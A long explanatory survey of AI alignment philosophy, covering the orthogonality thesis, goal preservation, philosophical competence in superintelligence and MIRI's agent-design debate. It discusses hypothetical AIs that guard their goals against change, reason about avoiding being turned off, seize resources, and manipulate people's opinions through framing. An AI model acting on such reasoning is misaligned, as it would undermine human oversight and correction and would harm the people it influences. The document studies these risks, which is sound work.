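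The example illustrates the orthogonality thesis, which Armstrong defended against Dai. Bostrom's (2012) version in *The Superintelligent Will* is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else, as acquiring steel is for the paperclip maximiser. The qualifier "more or less" allows for a few paradoxical exceptions, such as the goal of being as stupid as possible.

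The orthogonality thesis is about which designs are possible. According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, it does not address whether anyone would want to build a paperclip maximiser, and it also allows for nice AIs. It conflicts with the view that any AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all thinking beings. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* criticises people for moving from the modest claim about possible designs to the much stronger claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation.

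### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity from two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind people have but more of it, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goals one has. A chess program, for example, can get much stronger without its goal changing. If the meanings differ, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

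Müller and Cannon then tried reading both premises as claims about general intelligence. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing and give it up. An intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same, so on this reading the second premise looks doubtful.

Suppose instead that both claims concern instrumental intelligence. A chess program that knows only the board threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it would win more often with more computers. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider "frame", and consider it an important feature of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. If a machine can widen its frame this far, they see no reason for it to stop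 before asking whether its goal is a good one.

The general doesn't really support their point, though. She gives up the battle to win the war, and never asks whether the war is worth winning. A wider frame gives an agent more means to choose from, but the agent can consider all of them without questioning its goal.

### Häggström's reply

Müller and Cannon listed four ways a superintelligence might keep a foolish goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, ruled out two and based the reply on the other two.

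The system might be unable to reflect on its goals. Häggström says this contradicts the definition of superintelligence, since ethical reasoning is clearly a domain of interest. But "virtually all domains" allows exceptions, and if a system has 17 strengths and three gaps, reflecting on its goals could be one of the gaps. AIXI receives its rewards from outside and can't question them.

Or the system might revise its goals but not act on the new ones. Häggström rules this out as well, because in AI research a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. That definition works for a system with one consistent aim, but less well for people, who can sincerely decide to give up smoking and then light a cigarette.

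A third possibility is that the system can reflect on its final goal but doesn't. It would constantly review its instrumental goals, because choosing good ones is part of being intelligent. Häggström found it unclear how often it would review its final goal. People review theirs more than other animals do, which might suggest that a smarter machine would do so even more, but this could depend on how its designers built it. The system would be dangerous if it only put off the question for long enough. One reader of Müller and Cannon's paper imagined an AI that destroys all life, spends 30 million years proving theorems about Go, and only then notices that Go doesn't matter.

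Häggström relied mostly on the remaining possibility, that the system reflects on its goal and keeps it. Suppose something leads the paperclip maximiser to consider preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Keeping its present goal will nearly always produce more of them, so it keeps that goal.

A paperclip maximiser could sometimes have reason to give up its goal. Häggström imagined a more powerful AI that captures the maximiser and threatens to destroy it, along with any paperclips the captor finds, unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser agrees because that yields the most paperclips. Häggström noted that causal and evidential decision theory both recommend accepting, but that functional decision theory, under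 which an agent should resist some kinds of blackmail, apparently doesn't. So whether the system would give up its goal can depend on which decision theory it follows.

Müller and Cannon had also asked why a superhuman Go program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Killing all humans has negative utility". Häggström replied that the program could consider the second thought, since people can. But it might not accept the thought, because a very intelligent agent is less likely than a stupid one to reach false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the second thought is false. If it means less pleasure in the world, the program could accept it and carry on, because it isn't trying to produce pleasure.

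### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström's argument assumes that a rational agent evaluates the future by its present goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The usual argument that AIs will protect their goals appeals only to means-rationality. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has.

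One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem* used the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she paints as planned on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second, so by the paper's account she is never irrational. The critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to it.

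A pair of sums makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a machine will make a million paperclips a day for 100 days, but could switch tonight to planting trees. Let V_t(s_t) be the value of day t's state of the world, s_t, by the goal the machine has on that day. It could maximise either of these:

- Σ V₁(s_t), which scores every day by today's goal. Keeping the goal is worth 100 million paperclips and switching is worth one million, so the machine keeps it.
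- Σ V_t(s_t), which scores each day by that day's goal. As a commenter pointed out, this machine would want to change its goal immediately to something very easy to achieve.

Marian's critic is right about goals like hers. She wants the wall to be blue whether or not she still cares about it, so she has a reason to press the button. But intelligence doesn't require a machine's goals to take that form. The authors claim only that it wouldn't be instrumentally irrational for an AI to change its goals, and they don't predict that it would. In the discussion, one of them found it plausible that AIs would protect their goals for other reasons, for example because people build them to have preferences like our own.

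### Could instrumental intelligence alone be dangerous?

Müller and Cannon answered critics in an online discussion of their paper. One reader asked why an instrumental intelligence couldn't improve itself and seize resources. They replied that such an intelligence would be very limited, and that a threat to humanity's existence seems to need a fairly high degree of generality, one that would exclude orthogonality.

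Another reader answered that a paperclip maximiser could do any task that people know how to grade, if doing it well led to more paperclips. It would write a philosophy essay or predict what an ethical person would do, and it could design better AI through engineering and programming without doubting its goals. This seems right. Widening the frame to include the off switch means learning a fact about cause and effect, and a machine can learn any number of such facts without asking whether paperclips are worth having. It may even have to understand ethics to predict people, but it could do that without adopting ethical goals, just as a detective can understand a murderer's motives without sharing them.

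Another reader asked people to imagine being certain that everyone around them was an unconscious simulation, and that all real people, locked in secret prisons, would be tortured forever unless White won a particular game of Go. Such a person would bribe the opponent, take great care to stay alive, and dismiss the idea that anything mattered more than the game. They would accept and reject nearly the same thoughts as Müller and Cannon's Go program, despite having ordinary human intelligence. The comparison is imperfect because this person cares about Go only for the sake of other people, but it shows that a general reasoner can have a very narrow aim and still be able to consider any thought.

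The authors had meant that superintelligence would definitely be out of control, but they conceded that the argument might not need so strong a premise. They also said they had no theory of goals, and that an agent may need to keep some goal fixed to judge anything at all. They denied having claimed that AI poses no existential risk, and their paper warns that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

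### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Dung (2024) argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions and write the best ethics papers without caring about the conclusions. It could be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it.

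Each side relies on an assumption about motivation. Müller and Cannon assume that seeing that a goal isn't worth pursuing can lead an agent to drop it, as it sometimes does in people. Dung and Häggström assume that a consideration moves an agent only if it bears on something the agent already wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a related thesis, that taking suitable means to one's ends is all there is to practical rationality. If that thesis is true, refusing to act morally need not be irrational. We couldn't find out which assumption about motivation is right by measuring how well a system solves problems.

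People seem to be a counterexample to Dung's view, since they do change their goals. Dung replies that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Dung also suggests that people may differ from machines in this respect. The first reply is weaker, because hunger strikers can starve to death for a cause. They still feel hungry, but their hunger doesn't determine what they do.

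According to Häggström, moral insight could stop the paperclip maximiser only if objective moral truths existed, a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. He called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He also admitted that the argument that the maximiser would keep its goal is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable goals like paperclip maximisation are possible.

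Philosophers disagree about these conditions. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, which ties moral judgement to motivation. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are less likely to be internalists, so the share is probably lower.

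Dung argues that even strong internalism offers no protection. On this view, anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motivation not to do it. But a professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists would say that this professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, not that such a person can't exist. They would say the same of a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

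In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine birds that find it deeply correct to have a prime number of stones in a nest. In *Orthogonality*, a page on the book's companion website, one bird says that thirteen stones really is correct and nine isn't, and that aliens with other aims don't disagree, because they aren't asking that question. If morality is like this, a machine could understand our moral judgements perfectly and make no mistake by ignoring them.

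### Whether some abilities require some goals

According to Dung, the way to undermine the thesis is to show that an agent can't have, or can't learn, certain abilities without certain goals. The philosopher Peter Railton, citing research on psychopaths, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other, so engineers might be unable to remove one without damaging the other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic on the broader ground that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs.

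Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, provides some evidence for the other side. Developers can train the same kind of system to excel at earning almost any reward. Some video-game programs have learned to collect points by going round in circles, which takes skill but serves no useful purpose. Dung leaves open whether training with just any reward could produce a wide range of complex real-world abilities.

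The goals that make a learner more capable may not make it safer. A commenter on *Emergent Morality in AI Weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* pointed out that rewarding a program only for beating Minecraft fails in practice, whereas rewarding it for exploring and gathering resources works much better. So some goals probably do make a learner more capable, but these are goals like curiosity and acquiring things. A machine that wanted to gather resources for their own sake would be no safer than the paperclip maximiser. To reassure us, concern for others would also have to make a learner more capable, as in Railton's suggestion.

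### What a definition settles

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that working out which goals are worth pursuing could itself be a form of intelligence. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) instead calls this ability wisdom and keeps it separate from intelligence. The paperclip maximiser could qualify as superintelligent under either usage. If the definition of superintelligence includes reflecting on goals, the maximiser must be able to do this better than we can, but it might still decide to make paperclips.

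The paperclip maximiser's goal also gives opponents nothing to exploit, because pursuing it isn't a mistake by the machine's own preferences. Conflicting preferences, however, can be exploited: a machine that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A might pay a dollar for each swap and lose three dollars each time it got back to where it started. It would have an instrumental reason to notice this and make its preferences consistent, even if it had no interest in ethics.

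To consider where reflection would lead, Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order holds. There may instead be a moderate number of stopping points, in which case designers would have to start the system near a good one.

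A single stopping point might not be good for us either. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it. Bostrom considered the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that discovered this and acted on it would have reason to turn all available matter, including us, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested letting it have almost the whole accessible universe while we keep something like the Milky Way.

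## Systems strong in science and weak in philosophy

Bostrom's compromise would let a superintelligence act while people still disagree about which morality is true. Dai has long argued that advanced technology will force many more decisions of this kind. A system, or a civilisation that relies on such systems, could become far better than us at science but no better at philosophy.

Science has gotten ahead of philosophy before. In the 1950s, hospital ventilators began to keep some patients' hearts beating after their brains had permanently stopped working. Doctors knew the physical facts but still had to decide whether these patients were dead. A Harvard committee proposed an influential answer only in 1968. Doctors could have revised that answer if it had turned out badly, but Dai worries most about choices that nobody will be able to revise.

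### Dai's argument

In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), Dai considered an AI that takes over the universe in order to make the best possible use of it. The AI would need a complete moral theory to know which arrangements of matter are valuable, and that theory would depend on answers about consciousness and the nature of minds. It would also need the right decision theory and the right theory of knowledge, or it might go on making bad decisions for ever. Dai saw three ways for its designers to deal with these open questions:

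- They could answer the questions themselves and program the answers into the AI. But human philosophers make slow progress, and the designers would also have to anticipate every philosophical question the AI might ever face.
- The AI could get its answers from the minds of human philosophers, for example by simulating them, without its designers understanding how philosophers make progress. But it would probably need superhuman power before it could run the simulations, so nobody could test the arrangement safely, and it might cause a disaster before it had any answers.
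- The designers could work out what doing philosophy consists of, a subject Dai calls metaphilosophy, and write it down as an algorithm. Dai thought this might be the most promising approach, but few people had tried it and there was no visible progress.

Dai also said the problem might solve itself, because being philosophical might be "a natural attractor for any superintelligence", but saw no way to be confident of this in advance.

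One commenter replied that an AI doesn't need the answers to start well. It could protect a definition of its goal that it can't yet evaluate, remove the immediate dangers, and give simulated philosophers as long as they need to work the definition out. Dai doubted that anyone could get something so complicated right on the first try. Another commenter would have been happy with an AI that made life on Earth better and left the rest of the universe for later. Dai asked how such an AI would stop people from, for example, creating private simulations full of suffering. The commenter answered that this would require power over people, but not over the universe. The AI would still have to judge which simulations contain real suffering, so it couldn't postpone all the philosophical questions.

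Later versions of the argument don't need an AI that rules the universe. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) applies it to a civilisation of people and AIs together, and describes philosophy as what we do with questions when we have no other established method for them. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (also 2019) holds that a good long-term future depends on getting many such questions right. In 2026, Dai discussed with Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, whether the wisdom of the leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. They also discussed whether a good future requires people to agree about philosophy, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

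### Weak and strong philosophical competence

"Good at philosophy" can mean two quite different things, which Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, separated in an online discussion:

- Weak philosophical competence is skill at complex questions that have empirical answers which nobody can test yet, but where a clear way of thinking leads to better predictions. One example is whether an AI with a new design would do something that its users, if they understood it, would consider terrible.
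- Strong philosophical competence is skill at all philosophical questions, including those that seem to have no empirical answer at all, such as whether there are objective moral truths.

Cotton-Barratt expected systems to have some weak competence by the time they approach strong superintelligence. It is useful for many tasks, and developers can select for it by setting practice problems whose answers they know and the AI doesn't. Weak competence would also help researchers build AIs that reliably try to do what people want. Cotton-Barratt made no claim about strong competence, and didn't claim that weak competence would be enough to design an AI we could safely put in charge of everything.

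The other participant in the discussion was less optimistic, and put the chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at 30 or 40 per cent. This estimate has three conditions:

- "By default" means that developers make no special effort to give the system this ability.
- The estimate assumes that developers have already succeeded in making the system try to do what they want.
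- "Philosophically competent" means that the system wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, through philosophical incompetence.

Read literally, it implies a 60 or 70 per cent chance that a well-meaning superintelligence would cause such a catastrophe if nobody worked on the problem. But the third condition concerns results, not ability. A system poor at philosophy would count as competent if it knew this and left the dangerous decisions alone, and even one better than any philosopher would count as incompetent if it made a single disastrous mistake. The participant based the estimate mostly on Dai's arguments, and partly on OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that improved much more on calculus and chemistry than on writing. Such evidence goes out of date quickly. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) warns against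 assuming that AI will only get better at what it can already do, since it has rapidly acquired new skills in the past few years.

### Why competence might come by default

The quickest argument is from definition. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, writes that superintelligences will by definition be vastly better than us at the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith therefore worries less about whether advanced AIs will be able to do such philosophy than about whether they will be disposed to. Like other arguments from the definition, this leaves open whether the first systems to transform science will have the ability, and Carlsmith accepts that getting it early may take deliberate investment.

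The other arguments concern how the ability might arise. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay by Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, compares AI training with evolution. Giving the right answer to Newcomb's problem did not help our ancestors have more children. They evolved general reasoning because it was useful for other things, and people later used it for philosophy. We now know, for example, that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with all our memories in place, though no experiment could show this. If philosophical ability arose in people as a by-product, it could arise in machines too, especially if their developers want them to think clearly.

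The comparison shows that such a by-product is possible, but the human case is not very encouraging about its quality. Humans developed modern physics in a few centuries but still haven't settled whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. An AI with our balance of abilities at a higher level would have the gap that worries Dai. The essay also acknowledges that reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent. Someone who starts by believing that only people born on a Tuesday matter could reason carefully for a lifetime and end up with a consistent theory built on that belief.

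An AI can learn from what people have written, though. It may pick up our intuitions, such as that pointless agony is bad, and centuries of arguments. The essay judged that current models answered philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but not as well as doctoral students. It also considered the objection that an AI that can't feel pain might not be able to understand why pain is bad. In that case, it suggested, we could build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. But we would first have to know which machines are conscious, which is one of the hard questions.

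The essay proposes a ladder for getting beyond the human level. Philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers use the grades to train AIs that are somewhat better than the philosophers, and those AIs grade the next generation. This relies on recognising philosophy better than one's own, which people can often do. Many readers can tell that Derek Parfit was an outstanding moral philosopher, for example, without being able to write like him. However, readers today are helped by decades of criticism that found the weak points in Parfit's arguments, while the graders would be judging new arguments without that help. In a conversation with the essay's author, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that AIs could evaluate one another well enough for such a scheme to work.

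Finally, philosophy needs no laboratories. Experiments will probably slow a superintelligence's work in physics and medicine, but it could work on Newcomb's problem as fast as it could think. The same is true of mathematics, where AI has made rapid progress. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and developers can reward an AI for producing a correct one. Nobody can check a theory of personal identity this way, so philosophy isn't easy for an AI to learn just because it needs no experiments.

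### Why it might not

Developers train AIs most easily where they can check the answers. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) calls poetry and philosophy "semi-verifiable" because their standards of quality are hard to turn into a test. Carlsmith thinks ethics may be even harder than other subjects that lack quick feedback. We can't yet grade a forecast about 2040, but we can grade old forecasts made by the same methods. We can't do this in ethics, because we can find out which views became popular but not whether they were right.

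Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, measured some philosophical skill without having to know the right conclusions about questions such as free will or utilitarianism. They collected 951 criticisms of various positions, rated them by hand for qualities such as correctness and relevance, and compared the models' ratings with their own. For each pair of criticisms of the same position, a model received no penalty if it put them in the same order as the human rater. Otherwise, the penalty was the difference between the two human ratings.

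One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

The first premise doesn't contain an "ought", because it only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The three human raters gave overall scores between 0 and 0.05 to the criticism that it does, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave that criticism 0.9 and called it excellent. The raters gave nearly full marks to a different criticism, that the second premise contains the "ought" because it implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do.

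The results support both sides. Models with greater general ability were better judges, so philosophical judgement does seem to improve with general ability. The best, GPT-5, had an average loss of 0.080, less than half the 0.173 for random ratings. But extra step-by-step reasoning, which developers train mostly on mathematics and code, made little difference. In ten comparisons of the same or closely matched models with and without it, it helped in six, hurt in three and made no difference in one, and the differences were generally small compared with the margins of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that this kind of training doesn't carry over to philosophy. If so, the methods that have improved AI fastest in mathematics may widen the gap between its mathematical and philosophical abilities.

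These results are for models from 2025 or earlier. One rater supplied most of the test's human judgements. Weak criticisms often came from AI models and long, strong ones from the researchers, so a model might score well by recognising the style. The test also can't reveal superhuman philosophical ability, since a model would lose points for being right where the rater was wrong.

Commercial incentives are probably weak as well. A customer finds out within minutes that a program doesn't run, but may never find out that an argument about the moral status of embryos was bad, and may prefer an AI that agrees with them. Cooper and colleagues worried that training models to please users or to be safe might make them worse at questioning accepted ideas, though their overall ranking didn't show this. Participants in Forethought's conversation also discussed whether developers who reject conclusions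 that seem weird could lock in mediocre moral views. These pressures mostly affect strong competence, because companies have good reasons to want weak competence, which makes AIs better at planning and research.

*Can AI do philosophy?* describes a way around the lack of feedback proposed by Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI. Developers would train many superintelligences to reason in different ways, with some relying more on intuition, for example, and others more on simplicity. They would see which were most accurate on questions with answers we can check, such as forecasts and physics problems, then trust those systems on the questions we can't check.

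This would eliminate many bad reasoners, but it can't choose between two that differ only on the questions that matter. Suppose one AI believes that a perfect copy of a person is the same person continuing to live, and another believes it is a new person. Both predict exactly what the copy will do and say, so they score the same on every forecast. If people then ask whether they may destroy the originals after copying them, the two AIs give opposite answers, and their forecasts give no reason to prefer either. The essay accepts that correct answers may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60 per cent that it is possible in principle to create AIs that answer important moral questions correctly.

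### An irreversible decision

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about AI and wisdom describes a hypothetical scenario in which two copies of an AI have mastered every subject where objective feedback is available and made the world safe. They wonder whether to cooperate with superintelligences that are too far away to contact and that love creating pointy shapes. One copy estimates a 0.213 probability that these distant AIs make decisions the way it does.

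To see why that number matters, suppose the AI is about to send out probes that will settle 100 galaxies, and nobody can recall or reprogram them. It could have the probes fill 10 of the galaxies with pointy shapes, which the people it serves don't care about, in the hope that the distant AIs are doing something similar for those people. If the distant AIs decide as it does, they will share when it shares, and what they do will be worth 60 galaxies to the people it serves. If they don't, its choice is no evidence about theirs.

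A causal agent would ignore this hope, because its choice can't affect the distant AIs, and would see only the cost of 10 galaxies. For an evidential agent, sharing is worth 60c − 10, where c is the probability that they decide alike:

| Probability that the distant AIs decide alike | Value of sharing, evidential theory | Value of sharing, causal theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4 galaxies | −10 galaxies |
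| 21.3% | +2.8 galaxies | −10 galaxies |
| 50% | +20 galaxies | −10 galaxies |

The right choice therefore depends on which decision theory is correct and, if it is evidential decision theory, on whether the probability is above one in six. The AI can't settle either question with its excellent physics, and if it chooses wrongly, it will never find out, because it will never observe the distant AIs.

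In the post, the second copy asks why the first trusts the principles that led it to 0.213. The first answers that they worked well in the past and in complicated simulations. The second objects that principles are the standards for judging what "working" means. The copies then decide to look up their developers' views on such questions and idealise them, until one asks what "idealise" means.

The AI could wait, since nothing forces it to launch the probes today, but waiting helps only if it gets better at these questions in the meantime, and it needs some standard for what counts as better. The post gives the example of an AI that commits to doing what a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted, and defines "maximally wise" as having its present hypotheses and its present principles for assigning probabilities. If it later came to doubt those principles, it would still be bound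 by them, like the causal agent that rewrites itself once and is then stuck with the result.

The same difficulty affects Carlsmith's proposal that AIs should do philosophy as humans would on reflection. People might reach different conclusions depending on what they read first, whom they talked to and how long they spent on it, and deciding which of these conclusions count as ours on reflection is a philosophical question. So the proposal doesn't fully replace philosophy with an empirical question about what people would conclude, which would need only weak competence.

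### Manipulation, and mistakes that don't matter

Carlsmith also gives a more familiar example, the difference between persuading someone and manipulating them. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but emotional rhetoric is a harder case. A superintelligence could predict how people would respond to almost anything it said, so it would constantly face choices about how to influence them that no teacher or advertiser has faced.

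Suppose such a system knows that a person will approve a plan if it describes the benefits first and reject the plan if it describes the risks first. It can't avoid the problem by asking the person which order is fair, because it can also predict how the answer depends on the way it asks. Whichever order it chooses, it in effect decides whether the person approves the plan. One such choice rarely matters much, but if AIs made billions of them with a poor understanding of what counts as manipulation, people might gradually lose control of their own opinions and then find it hard to notice the AIs' mistake.

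Carlsmith also thinks people exaggerate how much philosophy a safe AI needs. An AI doesn't need a theory of ethics to know that its developers don't want it to kill everyone or lie about its motives. People often get philosophical questions wrong without serious consequences. Some questions, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, don't matter, and borderline cases are often less important because they are borderline. If an AI isn't sure how to handle a question, it can usually ask. Carlsmith therefore suggests first building AIs that follow instructions safely, then using them to work on the harder questions. This is a good answer to the claim that we must solve philosophy in advance, but it works only if people and AIs postpone irreversible decisions. Carlsmith accepts that this approach doesn't work for manipulation, because the AIs that help with the research will already be able to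 manipulate the researchers.

A critic of Dai argued that we would notice if an AI was bad at philosophy, just as we would notice if it was bad at mathematics, and wouldn't give it power. Dai replied that people may not be able to defend themselves against bad philosophical arguments from AIs trained to persuade, and that some people may use new technology to make their present values permanent, out of loyalty to a religion or ideology. Unlike most bad economic policies, a mistake of this kind can't be undone. Dai was uncertain about much of this and thought the uncertainty left a lot of room for risk.

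Opponents could exploit some philosophical weaknesses. The post on wisdom describes Alice, who has to accept or reject Bob's offers of a share of a prize. Because she is afraid of conflict, she commits to accepting anything above 20 per cent. If Bob knows this, he offers 21 and keeps 79. Alice hadn't thought of Yudkowsky's suggestion to accept unfair offers only some of the time. If she considers an even split fair, she could accept an offer of 21 per cent slightly less than 63 per cent of the time. Bob would then expect slightly less than 50 (0.63 × 79), so he would do better to offer half. A superintelligence that made Alice's mistake could lose in every negotiation with someone who had a better theory of bargaining. But opponents would need to know the better theory, and people don't agree on one for most philosophical questions. In the example of the probes, nobody could profit from the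 mistake.

### One domain among many?

Bostrom's 2014 definition allows a superintelligence to be bad at philosophy if philosophy is just one domain among many. On Carlsmith's account, philosophy is how we decide to extend our concepts and practices to new cases. A system that is very good at science produces such cases faster than anyone else. For example, nobody had to decide whether a patient with a beating heart was dead until engineers built ventilators. Carlsmith's account therefore suggests that a weakness in philosophy matters more as a system's science improves, unlike a weakness at solving Rubik's Cubes.

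So philosophy does govern how a system uses its other abilities, at least for large, hard-to-reverse decisions that depend on a disputed question. But that isn't a good reason to include philosophical ability in the definition of superintelligence. A system could defeat us with weapons and persuasion while holding confused views about personal identity, and we would still want a word for it.

Requiring superiority in philosophy would also guarantee less than it seems to. Philosophers disagree about most of the questions in this section, so an AI could argue better than all of them and still be wrong about what to do with 100 galaxies. *Can AI do philosophy?* argues similarly that AIs that merely resemble extremely sharp philosophers would be sensible and careful but would probably still miss most of the value the future could have. Forethought's conversation also raised the question of whether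 we could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy. If we couldn't, we wouldn't be able to tell whether any system met a definition with this requirement.

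## Learned AI systems with no explicit theory of good reasoning

The causal agent, AIXI and the agent that acts only on proofs each follow an explicit rule, so people can study the rule and work out where it will fail. Nobody wrote down the rules by which today's leading AI systems reason. Developers train a large neural network to predict text, reward it for solving problems, and then test it to find out what it can do. Such a system may be excellent at mathematics even though nobody has a theory of why its reasoning works.

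### The dispute about a simple core

Before these systems existed, researchers disagreed about whether anyone would need such a theory. MIRI pursued a programme called "highly reliable agent design" to describe the basic parts of reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. Its topics included how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, how it should make decisions when others can predict it, and how it can trust successors it can't simulate.

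In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares, who led MIRI, used a thought experiment to argue for theory. He claimed that even with a computer the size of Jupiter and a goal as simple as filling the universe with as much diamond as possible, we couldn't write the program. A method like AIXI's would search for programs that reproduce its observations, but it would treat each of them as a black box. To count diamonds, the machine would have to look inside its model of the world and find the carbon atoms. It would also have to keep track of what it meant by "diamond" after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles.

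Soares compared this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could play perfectly with unlimited computing power, but a practical program that could beat the world champion came almost half a century later. Soares accepted that researchers can get far by trial and error. They could probably have built good neural networks without understanding probability theory, but they wouldn't have known to look for hypotheses with a prior probability of zero, which their systems could never learn.

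In 2017 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, divided an AI's reasoning into two kinds. Top-level reasoning works in ways the designers understand, and subsystem reasoning happens inside parts they don't. In AlphaGo, the search through possible moves is top-level, while whatever the neural network does when it judges a position is subsystem reasoning. KataGo's developers likewise knew the formula that picks the next move to examine, but had to guess how the network counted liberties.

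Taylor used the distinction to reconstruct MIRI's main worry:

1. The first AIs powerful enough to decide humanity's future will be good at general planning, meaning that they predict the effects of their actions and choose accordingly.
2. The usual way of developing AI won't produce this ability at the top level.
3. So the ability will arise in a subsystem.
4. A planner that arises there will probably have a more or less random goal.
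5. So these AIs will pursue something people don't want, with catastrophic results.

Cotton-Barratt, who also took part in the discussion, doubted the first step most. An AI might decide the future by planning well in a few domains, as AlphaGo plans moves without any model of the physical world.

Taylor's two kinds of reasoning differ in what the designers understand. What the system understands is a separate matter:

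| | The system can examine its rule | The system can't |
|---|---|---|
| Designers understand the rule | A causal agent that can read its own code | AIXI |
| Designers don't | A trained model that can accurately describe and criticise its own methods | KataGo's network |

A system that nobody understands could still be good at reasoning about itself. Whether training tends to produce such a system depends partly on what good reasoning is like. Taylor reported a strong intuition at MIRI that good reasoning has a simple core, which theoretical research could find.

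Soares argued that good reasoning has a short description, and that people who know it will be better able to design machines whose reasoning they can inspect. Soares found it plausible that any highly capable system must contain this core of good reasoning somewhere, but the argument didn't depend on that. In Soares's view, developers could probably build a system capable of a decisive strategic advantage without understanding the core, and that system would be much harder to align. Soares would have been less worried if developers had to understand good reasoning first.

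Another commenter expected subsystems to become very capable without any such core. They would improve by rapid trial and error, become a pile of hacks with no simple description, and perhaps eventually "hack" themselves to death.

If training finds a general core, a system that learns to weigh evidence well should apply that skill to its forecasts, its experiments and its own mistakes, so its reflective skills should improve together. If training produces a pile of hacks, each blind spot should disappear separately, when training rewards fixing it.

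### Dewey's doubts

Daniel Dewey ran technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had given MIRI a grant. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), Dewey agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfying descriptions of how an AI should reason. But he gave MIRI's programme only about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI when advanced AI first became possible, assuming that the programme matured and researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after allowing for other research.

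Dewey had three main reasons:

- Early advanced AIs probably wouldn't fit MIRI's formalisms. Dewey put the chance that the work would apply to them at roughly 25 per cent, and had found no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system.
- Few AI researchers were enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers, and they saw little potential in them for reducing risk. Dewey didn't treat this as decisive, because professional philosophers had also mostly ignored MIRI's work on decision theory, which Dewey considered a significant advance.
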